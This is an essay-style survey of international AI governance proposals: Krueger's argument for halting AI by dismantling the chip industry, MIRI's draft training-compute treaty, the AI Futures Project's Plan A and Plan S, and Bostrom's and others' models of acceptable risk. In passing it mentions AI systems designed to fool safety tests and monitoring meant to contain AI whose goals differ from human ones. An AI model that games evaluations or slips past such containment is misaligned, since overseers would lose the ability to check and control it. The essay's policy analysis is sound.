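# Whether an international regime that allows some AI development could reduce AI risk to an acceptable level

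## The question and the three answers to it

An international AI regime is a set of rules by which states jointly limit the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI). States have not agreed on one for the most capable systems, and supporters of such a regime disagree about what it should do. Some want a halt, an agreement that stops the development of more capable general AI, whether or not existing systems stay in use. Others prefer a permissive regime, which lets developers keep building more capable general AI within agreed limits and under supervision. A third group doubts that rival states can restrain AI at all. The dispute is about whether a permissive regime could reduce the risk from AI to an acceptable level, or whether only a halt could.

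One danger is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, uses this term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence from before December 2025, the experts judged that AI systems could not yet pose this risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as acting autonomously. Another danger is catastrophic misuse. The experts found that criminals and state-associated attackers were already using AI in cyber operations. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

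War is another danger, since a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a motive to strike first. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, says an AI race could lead to a third world war, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview summary. Finally, a company or government with sole control of the most powerful systems might dominate everyone else.

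These dangers cross borders. People in any country can use a model trained in another, and a developer who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall it. An engineered pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system would harm countries that had no part in making it. Yet a government still has a reason not to act alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 blog post, imagines Washington in the late 2020s reasoning that if the United States slows down by itself, China will carry on with its own research. Officials in Beijing can reason the same way about the United States.

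In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither step limits what anyone may build. At a summit in Shenzhen that November, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents evidence that the story of a race rests on misconceptions about China's priorities and damages cooperation. If that is right, better information could reduce distrust, although each side would still want to check on the other.

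### Compute, training and superintelligence

Most proposals for a regime start from compute, the computing power that developers need to make and run AI. Specialised chips, mostly housed in data centres, supply it. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, which makes them easier to govern than data or ideas.

Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, a program processes large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal connections to reduce its mistakes. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In inference, the finished model is run, for instance to answer a question or write software. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from using more compute when running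 them. A ban on very large training runs would therefore leave other routes to more capable AI open.

Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No developer has built it. People who fear it reason that nobody could overrule such a system if its goals differed from ours. But anyone who controlled it would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, and that prospect makes it so hard for rivals to trust each other to hold back.

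### Krueger's argument for stopping

David Krueger is a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal and the research institute Mila. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when he went to Montreal to study AI, he was already concerned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. His April 2026 essay, *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, makes an unusually clear case for a halt.

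Krueger's claim is narrower than the title. He means that stopping is an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level than other forms of regulation are. He considers stopping a kind of regulation too. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026) describes how he would do it, through a treaty to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He also sets political difficulty aside, because he thinks people should first be clear about what ought to happen and then try to achieve it politically.

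Setting politics aside, the main remaining obstacle is competition between states. Krueger thinks the problem of making AI safe may be solvable, so he takes seriously the possibility that AI could give one nation or company control over the future. He finds it hard to imagine a stable situation unless governments are confident that their adversaries aren't secretly building very powerful AI. An agreement has to give them that confidence, and he sees three areas where a permissive regime would struggle to do so.

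The first is monitoring hardware. Under any agreement, inspectors need to know where the chips are, but under a permissive regime factories may keep making more of them. If the United States reported a shipment missing, even truthfully, China would have to take its word for it, or the agreement might collapse. Inspectors would also have to tell authorised computation from unauthorised. The simplest rule would be a fixed list of permitted uses that let people run existing models but not train them further, which Krueger already considers a form of stopping. Even under this rule, people could use existing models to automate research into better tools, or split a forbidden request into several permitted ones.

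To expand the list of permitted uses, the parties need standards for what to add. Krueger argues that no existing set of tests would show that an AI system will not "go rogue", and that developers can design a system to fool particular tests. Each government would have an incentive to favour tests that suit its own systems. Letting both sides add their own tests might not help, since fooling a test could be easier than devising one that nobody can fool. The two countries may also differ about what counts as safe. Krueger expects that they could resolve such differences, but negotiations could fail over any of them.

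Under a permissive regime, a country that breaks the agreement already has chips and capable models. It might train a more powerful model within months, which is little time to settle a dispute between nuclear powers. If a small modification of an existing model were enough, the warning time could shrink to days or even seconds. If the country first had to rebuild an entire chip industry, the others would probably have years to negotiate.

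Krueger concludes from this that it makes no sense to argue, as many people do, that governments should regulate AI in some other way because stopping it is too hard. Hidden chips and secret projects make a halt hard to enforce, but they make a permissive regime just as hard to enforce, and the permissive regime has further problems of its own. He makes a similar argument about mandatory safety tests. Their purpose is presumably to stop developers whose systems fail, so anyone who proposes them already assumes that some developers can be stopped.

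The comparison is strongest for the treaty that Krueger has in mind. A halt that let data centres keep running existing models would leave most of the hardware in place, and a government that broke it could move almost as fast as one that broke a permissive regime. The claim that stopping is easier to enforce therefore depends partly on removing the chips, which not every halt would do.

### The three positions

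Krueger holds that people who consider international governance necessary can coherently take one of three views:

1. The first position is that no international agreement can appreciably slow AI development or deployment in the areas that matter, including the military and industry.
2. The second position is that a halt would work, but that a regime allowing some development could also reach acceptable risk and keep more of AI's benefits.
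3. The third position is that only a halt can bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

He is not sure which is right, but writes that his "money is on" the third.

An earlier wording of the first position, in the LessWrong version of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* (2026), was that states cannot regulate AI internationally "in any substantive way". The later wording is harder to refute. A hotline between Washington and Beijing, for example, would arguably be substantive, but it would not slow AI development. Much of the evidence that people bring against pessimists has the same limitation. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes what its author calls a widespread belief that AI treaties are impossible, and points out that the European Union, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed laws governing AI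 in the past three years. Those laws show that governments can regulate AI at home, but not that rivals would slow down together.

The second position also has serious backers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project proposes an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040 while development continues. The project's researchers call the proposal Plan A.

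### Is the list complete?

There are four possibilities: both a halt and a permissive regime could reduce risk to an acceptable level, neither could, only a halt could, or only a permissive regime could. Krueger's list omits the last possibility, and his argument about enforcement is meant to show that nobody should believe it.

A commenter on LessWrong questioned why the argument sets aside political difficulty but counts the difficulty of getting states to comply, since breaking an agreement is as much a political decision as refusing to sign one. If both difficulties are set aside, the commenter argued, a permissive regime looks better than a halt because it keeps more of the benefits.

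Krueger called this a good point and answered with a thought experiment in which a magic wand lets you choose the policy the world adopts, but not how people behave afterwards. The policy must then withstand whatever incentives people have to break it. This is a sensible way to isolate the question of enforcement, and the commenter accepted it as such. But it does not support the list, because someone can agree that a permissive regime is harder to enforce and still think its other advantages outweigh that defect.

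The chance that a policy succeeds is the chance that states adopt it multiplied by the chance that it holds once adopted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt has a 10 percent chance of adoption and an 80 percent chance of holding, while a permissive regime has a 40 percent chance of adoption and a 30 percent chance of holding. The halt then succeeds 8 percent of the time and the permissive regime 12 percent, even though the halt is much easier to enforce. Krueger can fairly reply that if a permissive regime has almost no chance of holding, neither its popularity nor its benefits can make up for that. His essay gives reasons to think that chance is lower than for a halt, but it does not show that it is close to zero.

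Krueger also disputes that a permissive regime would be easier to adopt. In *On the political feasibility of stopping AI* (2026), he argues that once people are worried enough to demand anything substantial, they need to be only slightly more worried for getting rid of advanced chips to seem moderate. He thinks people can understand and trust a simple demand to stop more readily than a technical scheme that only experts can follow. Several commenters objected that profit and military advantage often outweigh public disapproval.

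Ron Bodkin, a technology executive, comes close to the view that Krueger leaves out. In a comment under Krueger's essay, he argued that governments could enact mandatory safety standards in time, but that support for a hard pause is far from mature enough. He would require developers to submit safety cases to independent reviewers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. Bodkin would start with the largest laboratories and tighten the standard as capabilities grow. He expects a pause to push development towards rogue actors and secret projects, and safety standards to keep it among commercial companies that outsiders can watch.

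Bodkin misread Krueger's essay as saying that there will never be a path to safe AI. The more interesting disagreement is about the effect of a strict standard. Bodkin accepts that no test can prove much with confidence, and he sees this as a reason to demand more of developers. But if no developer can meet the demand, a permissive regime with high standards stops development just as a halt does, and governments then have to enforce the stop against rivals who still own all their chips. Bodkin's approach has the advantage of starting sooner, but that does not remove the problem Krueger raises.

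David Manheim, a policy researcher who says he largely agrees with Krueger, objected to treating treaties, regulation and research as competitors, because he regards them as complements. In his view, research supplies definitions and ways of measuring, regulation makes companies use them, and treaties give states a reason not to defect. He thinks domestic law is the right tool against fraud, discrimination and similar harms, where a treaty would only get in the way, but that no single country's regulation can end a race between great powers. Krueger replied that he does not see stopping as opposed to other regulation. He thinks a halt would free countries to regulate according to their own values, with less worry about falling behind. Manheim's point is compatible with all three positions on the international race, but it suggests that the answer could change. Research that made compliance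 easier to check or safety easier to judge would help a permissive regime more than a halt, because a permissive regime depends more on both.

A person might well believe that an agreement would slow AI appreciably but still leave the risk too high, a view that fits none of the three positions. Kokotajlo calls Plan A the "least bad" plan he is aware of, and the least bad plan could still be unacceptably risky. The answer to the question therefore depends heavily on how much risk one considers acceptable.

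### What would decide between them

Much of the disagreement is about factual questions. One is whether states will agree to limits at all. If the United States and China would sign neither kind of agreement, the first position is correct, however good the technology for checking compliance. Another is whether each side could verify that the other was keeping an agreement they had signed. Verifying a halt might require little more than a reliable count of chips, while a permissive regime would also need a way to see what the chips are doing. A permissive regime would also need a way to judge whether a new system is safe. Without one, it would have to approve systems without knowing whether they are safe, or approve none.

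The remaining questions are about time. If a country breaks the agreement, how long would it need to build what the agreement forbids, and what could other countries do in that time short of war? How many years would the agreement last? A halt that collapsed after five years without progress on safety could return the world to the same race. A regime that allowed some development could last longer and still fail if that development produced dangerous systems before anyone knew how to control them.

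## What level of risk would be acceptable

Some people call the risk under an AI regime acceptable if it falls below a fixed ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, whatever the alternatives are. Others call it acceptable if the regime is better than anything else governments could do. A regime can meet either standard without meeting the other.

For example, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, even if governments carry it out. He likens this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but he thinks every alternative is worse. If he is right, Plan A passes the comparative test and fails any ceiling below 15 percent. Conversely, a regime with a 0.5 percent risk would pass a 1 percent ceiling but fail the comparative test if a halt were just as achievable,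 had only minor drawbacks and carried a 0.1 percent risk.

### Fixed ceilings

Other dangerous industries have much lower risk limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these limits with practice in frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds don't measure how likely a model is to cause harm.

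Kokotajlo's 15 percent risk comes to about 1.5 percent a year if it is spread evenly over 2029 to 2040, the years between the deal and superintelligence in his scenario. That is roughly 150 times the upper British limit for reactors, and a reactor accident would not threaten the whole species.

Even fixed risk ceilings depend partly on benefits. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), examines the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. It explains that government agencies in these industries commonly weigh a technology's benefits against its possible harm when deciding how much risk to accept. A one-in-a-billion limit is reasonable for aircraft partly because engineers can meet it and airlines can still fly. Nobody knows whether a developer of superintelligence could meet a similar limit.

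AI companies have set few numerical limits for themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which companies use for help with biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer at 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because its framework only implied one. The paper recommends that the developer state the maximum risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

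The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors (cited in Gan 2026, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*). Because the risk accumulates, a company that stayed exactly at the cap would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and three such companies would have a combined chance of about 30 percent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) notes that society accepts risk from all companies together, while discussions of risk management tend to look at one company at a time. A ceiling for an international regime would therefore need to cover the total risk worldwide over the whole life of the agreement.

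### How the estimates compare with the ceilings

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12 percent.

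Spread over the rest of the century, the sceptics' estimate is about 1 in 60,000 a year, which falls between the two British nuclear limits. The concerned group's estimate is almost 30 times the upper limit. So even the sceptics' figure is too high to count as "broadly acceptable" by nuclear standards, though a regulator might tolerate it in return for large benefits. Neither estimate assumes a particular regime.

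In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for a strict limit on risk. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a halt. They write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and they call even that chance unacceptable. They argue mainly from consistency, since governments impose strict precautions in the nuclear industry and elsewhere against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

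The comparison shows that a 10 percent risk would be extraordinarily high by existing standards. But a halt also has drawbacks and risks, so the comparison doesn't establish that a halt is the best response. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities, burden industry and financial markets, end the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think it is worthwhile because they consider racing to superintelligence more dangerous.

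That argument only compares a halt with a race, so a supporter of Plan A can agree with all of it. To also rule out a permissive regime, Scher and colleagues need their further claim that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Kokotajlo agrees that the problem is unsolved, but he thinks people could probably solve it with enough time and the help of trustworthy AIs that can do research as well as human experts.

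### The choice of baseline

The result of a comparative test depends on what the regime is compared with. European transport regulators use a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", that allows a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI companies make similar comparisons, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that the companies use different baselines, including their rivals' models. If every company compares its new model with others that are already dangerous, total risk can keep rising without any company noticing.

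In the baseline scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of two competing developers, a race ends in global catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A mutual pause that both sides keep for 24 months lowers this to 6.7 percent. Almost any international regime looks good compared with an 80 percent risk. It is harder for a regime to look good compared with other agreements that states might actually sign and keep. Kokotajlo bases his preference for Plan A on this second comparison, and says he might switch to Plan S, a shutdown of AI development for years, if it proved more feasible and more stable.

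### The costs of delay

Delaying superintelligence is also risky, because the world without it is dangerous. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence that did what people wanted could perhaps cure most diseases and reverse ageing. It might also help prevent wars and counter engineered pandemics. Until it arrives, people will continue to face those dangers, as well as the dangers of existing AI.

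Halting AI development at today's level could also forgo a very large increase in wealth. In the Plan A scenario, output roughly doubles every year even though development is slower than it could be. If that forecast is anywhere near right, a permissive regime would allow much of that growth before anyone built superintelligence, which is one of Kokotajlo's reasons for preferring it.

Economists have tried to estimate how much danger such gains could justify. In Charles Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom describes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer, because the faster it falls, the less reason they have to risk their lives for further growth. The tolerable risk is much greater if AI also lowers death rates.

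### Bostrom's model

Bostrom focuses on those lower death rates. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

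(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The 97 percent cut-off is far from robust. It depends mainly on the huge assumed gain in lifespan, and also on how much people value the distant future. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33 percent. Bostrom's later calculations typically discount future years by 3 percent annually, and at that rate the cut-off for the original choice is about 44 percent. Both of these are still very high levels of risk.

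Governments can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In the next version of the model, safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying of other causes. With an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay is about nine years if safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, and less than two years if it cuts the risk by 90 percent a year. If it cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, waiting helps too little to be worthwhile, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

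Bostrom's formula also implies a level of risk at which waiting should stop:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the death rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With Bostrom's death rates and a 10 percent yearly improvement in safety, the result is about 19 percent. It would then be right to launch a system with that chance of killing everyone, because more people would lose their chance of a very long life during the wait than the extra safety would save.

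Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It simplifies by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which gives people an average of 40 more years. The actual rate is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, since about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Using that rate in the formula lowers the stopping point from 19 percent to about 6 percent, although the stopping point would rise again as the people alive today grew older.

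Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have a system with roughly human-level general intelligence, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it in their work. He therefore often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving work into secret or military projects or turning into a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

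### Whose interests count

Bostrom's calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* consider only people who are alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out all future generations, whose interests Bostrom's own earlier work had emphasised. Extinction would kill everyone alive today and prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later. Delay harms future people far less, as long as humanity survives it. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper, a defender replied that considering only people alive now might not be the correct approach and may be only part of a more plausible view.

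The choice greatly affects how long to wait. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against other threats to humanity's survival and leaves out ordinary deaths. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a good outcome by more than the chance that something else destroys humanity in that year. Suppose that those other threats amount to 0.1 percent a year, an invented figure, and that safety work again reduces AI risk by a tenth each year. Waiting would then be worthwhile until AI risk fell to about 1 percent, which would take almost 30 years from a starting risk of 20 percent. With the same starting risk and the same progress on safety, Bostrom's simple model gives a delay of eight months.

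People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still disagree about whether a regime that launched superintelligence at a 15 percent risk was reckless or too cautious.

Haggstrom also thinks ordinary people have a right to be asked whether they accept the risk, an objection that would remain even if forecasts improved. He doubts they would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he suggests the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum. On this view, a regime that two governments negotiated by themselves could be illegitimate even if it was the safest one available. Experts appear to have some sympathy for wider participation. The 166 experts who responded to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither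 companies nor governments should set the limits alone.

### How reliable the probabilities are

None of these probabilities comes from a record of past events. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) explains why the nuclear industry's methods do not transfer easily to AI. Engineers assessing a reactor study a limited set of accidents that could damage its core. AI could cause harm in many more ways, and the systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so they have no accident statistics. Karnofsky, who is married to the president of Anthropic and discloses a financial interest in the AI industry, thinks mature risk management could take decades.

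*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that reviewers who applied the same 2022 framework for estimating AI risk still reached answers that differed by a factor of about a million. People also estimate different things, with some counting only extinction and others including any permanent loss of human control.

Formal models make their assumptions visible, but their risk estimates still depend on quantities that haven't been measured. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates a 6.7 percent risk for a two-year pause, assuming that a full-speed takeoff, the period in which AI greatly accelerates its own development, would last 18 months. If it would last 36 months, the risk after the same pause is 26.1 percent. That is still lower than the risk from a race, which rises to 87 percent, but it is no longer under a 10 percent ceiling.

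The productivity of safety research is another unknown. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, a number that comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Developers can keep the monthly risk under a ceiling close to 1 percent, with no more than a year's delay, only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government could not guarantee both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay.

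## The regimes that have been proposed

Proposals for an AI regime range from scrapping the chip industry to auditing large models, and most ban some activities while permitting others. A permissive regime differs from a halt in that it lets developers build more capable general AI, though it can include years in which nobody may train anything better. A halt can still let people run existing AI and even train small new models.

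### Scrapping the chips

Krueger proposes the strictest regime, which would get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He thinks governments could carry this out because the industry depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind, and the leading Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, is further back. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML relies on lenses from the German company Zeiss. All of these companies except SMIC are in the United States or countries friendly to it.

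Governments would compensate the companies and pay people to hand in chips that inspectors missed. They might also have to watch former chip engineers to stop anyone from secretly restarting the industry, although Krueger thinks this would fall far short of mass surveillance.

People would keep their phones and laptops, and Krueger thinks consumers would lose little apart from AI itself if a decade of progress in AI hardware were undone. But that exception is large. Most of today's AI services would stop along with the chips, so his plan goes beyond a halt on development. He doesn't specify who would run the treaty or what would end it. It is also unclear what would happen to TSMC, which makes phone processors as well as AI chips. Closing its best production lines would affect much more than AI, but sparing them would leave it able to make the forbidden chips.

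### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues would leave existing AI in use but stop developers from surpassing it. Their draft agreement of November 2025 sorts new training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also gives a limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training. Without that limit, developers could keep improving the large models they already have.

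The limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is four times the limit. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the compute the limit allows. Scher and colleagues suggest a cautious limit because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would make up a well-funded university laboratory's computing cluster, so the rule would not affect household computers.

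A rough calculation shows how well the chip limit would enforce the training limits. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half of an H100's top speed at low precision, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore break the approval rule quite easily, but breaking the ban would take a long time or many more chips. Several small groups might pool their chips over the internet, so the draft restricts research on training one model across many sites.

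Other restricted subjects include more efficient AI chips, new ways of making them, and training methods that would greatly raise capability or reduce the compute needed. Such advances would make small training runs more dangerous. Developers could still build narrow applications, for example in medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation.

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement by unanimous decision. A technical body under it would track chips and update the limits. A developer planning a monitored run would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve it. The technical body could pause the run if it found something alarming. It could also authorise certain specialised runs, such as ones for medicine or safety research.

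The draft sets no end date for the halt, which Scher and colleagues would keep until people can develop superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but any fundamental change would need the consent of the whole council, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place alone. A single member could also veto a lower training limit after better algorithms had made the old one unsafe. The head of the technical body could impose an emergency limit, but only for 30 days without the council's approval.

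A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the other members made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Members could use sanctions or, in an extreme case, targeted attacks against a country that tried to build it anyway.

Scher and colleagues believed these terms would be strict enough if governments adopted them at once, but warned that further progress could weaken the terms. Because the draft leaves existing models in use, the longer governments wait, the more capable AI will be when the halt begins. Yet MIRI does not expect governments to sign immediately. It suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then open channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits each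 could verify. The incident channel they agreed to open in September 2026 resembles part of the middle stage.

### Plan S

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a scenario in which AI dominates the American election of 2028 and the new president must choose a course. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) lists the choices. Besides Plan A and the shutdown (Plan S), the president could sabotage rival projects (Plan B), use the American lead to be more cautious (Plan C) or race to superintelligence (Plan D). Only Plan A and Plan S would create an international regime.

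In the scenario's version of Plan S, all major countries ban AI research, and the subject becomes as disreputable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Progress continues, but at least ten times more slowly than before. The comparison with cloning looks optimistic, because biologists know whether they are trying to clone a person, whereas much ordinary computer science could also help improve general AI.

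The authors gave Plan S less attention than Plan A. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them said that the shorter scenarios trail off without a definite outcome. In the version of Plan S they like best, governments first stop developers from making the most advanced AI more capable. The world then spends several years working out a safe and widely beneficial way forward, after which development resumes. The authors assume that any deal will eventually end, and they would rather plan the restart than have it follow the deal's collapse. Fear of such a collapse is also a main reason they prefer Plan A.

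Krueger's plan could be one way to carry out Plan S. When a reader asked why the governments in the scenario don't dismantle the chip industry, an author replied that doing so would be a variant of Plan S and might be at least as good as Plan A.

### Limiting chips while algorithms advance

A commenter who had spent many months working on *AI 2040* told the AI Futures Project about two alternatives to Plan A. One is a version of Plan S that aims to gain more than 25 years. The other, which the commenter calls Plan A*, would keep many of Plan A's arrangements but severely restrict the supply of compute. Researchers could still improve algorithms, but more slowly, because they need compute to test ideas at scale. The commenter thinks that in many cases this would by itself gain 15 to 30 years, compared with the ten years by which Plan A delays superintelligence, from 2030 to 2040.

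Plan A* is still a permissive regime, since developers could use each better algorithm to build a more capable model. How slowly AI would advance under it depends on how much algorithmic progress requires large amounts of compute. If someone found a much more efficient method on a small computer, a shortage of chips would do little to contain it.

Plan A instead lets compute grow and tries to hold algorithms back, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. The advantage is that governments can shut down data centres if the deal fails, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. The disadvantage is that the world accumulates a vast stock of chips, and a single clever algorithm could then get far more capability out of them.

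### Plan A

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do. According to Axios, the researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Krueger and MIRI would not accept that premise, and this disagreement explains why they propose prohibitions while Plan A sets a schedule for development.

The schedule nevertheless begins with a temporary worldwide halt to training new models. During the halt, which follows the deal between the United States and China, the two governments bring AI chips under control. Inspectors from both countries watch the factories, which may supply only licensed customers. Officials trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country can check how companies use them. Astral Codex Ten reports the plan's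 estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

Training resumes in the early 2030s. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still build the models, but under a capability limit that the United States and China raise together. People worldwide can use the results. Other countries follow the rules but have little say in them. In return, they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

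Developers must also publish their research, including how they design and train their models. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this would improve safety research, make dangerous practices easier to spot and let the public see which values companies put into their AI. It should also weaken the incentive to race, because a company gains less from a better algorithm if its rivals can copy it. The rule does not cover the trained models. If companies released their most advanced models for download, secret projects could use them to speed up their research, and anyone could remove the safeguards.

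Plan A supervises chips but lets companies keep adding them, so compute grows enormously. The governments in its scenario let the production of chips and robots grow at most fourfold a year, and by 2032 the American cap is 5 billion H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft would require supervision for a cluster of 17 H100-equivalents.

This supervision would extend to ordinary people's use of AI. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, the scenario would let companies devote at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to consumer services that keep no record of users' requests. They could devote up to 100 billion, a million times as many, to services without that protection. The essay's author finds this alarming because nearly all business and politics in the scenario depends on AI. One of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A would still work if a much larger share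 were private.

Development pauses again in the mid-2030s, after about five years of growth. By then AI matches top human experts and is cheaper and faster. Plan A stops there because, it argues, guards and monitoring could contain such systems even if their goals differed from ours, but would not work for superintelligence. According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a citizens' dividend supports everyone else. Meanwhile, vast numbers of AI systems work on how to make a superintelligence that people could trust. If they fail, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

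In the story, the pause ends in about 2040. Once governments are confident that AI shares human aims, they give it the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Astral Codex Ten says that this last step is quick only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the trusted AI advised waiting until 2100, governments should wait.

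Plan A also requires the two sides, if the deal collapses, to destroy the data centres that companies have built since it began, so that a new race would not start with far more compute than the old one had.

### Who makes the decisions under Plan A

Under Plan A, each government supervises its own companies without a global regulator, and open research lets other governments see what each has allowed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scenario's example of a dispute. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban, because testing a system before release shows little if the system keeps changing afterwards. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell until Xi accepts a ban that also binds the United States. In general, countries end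 up banning whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider unsafe.

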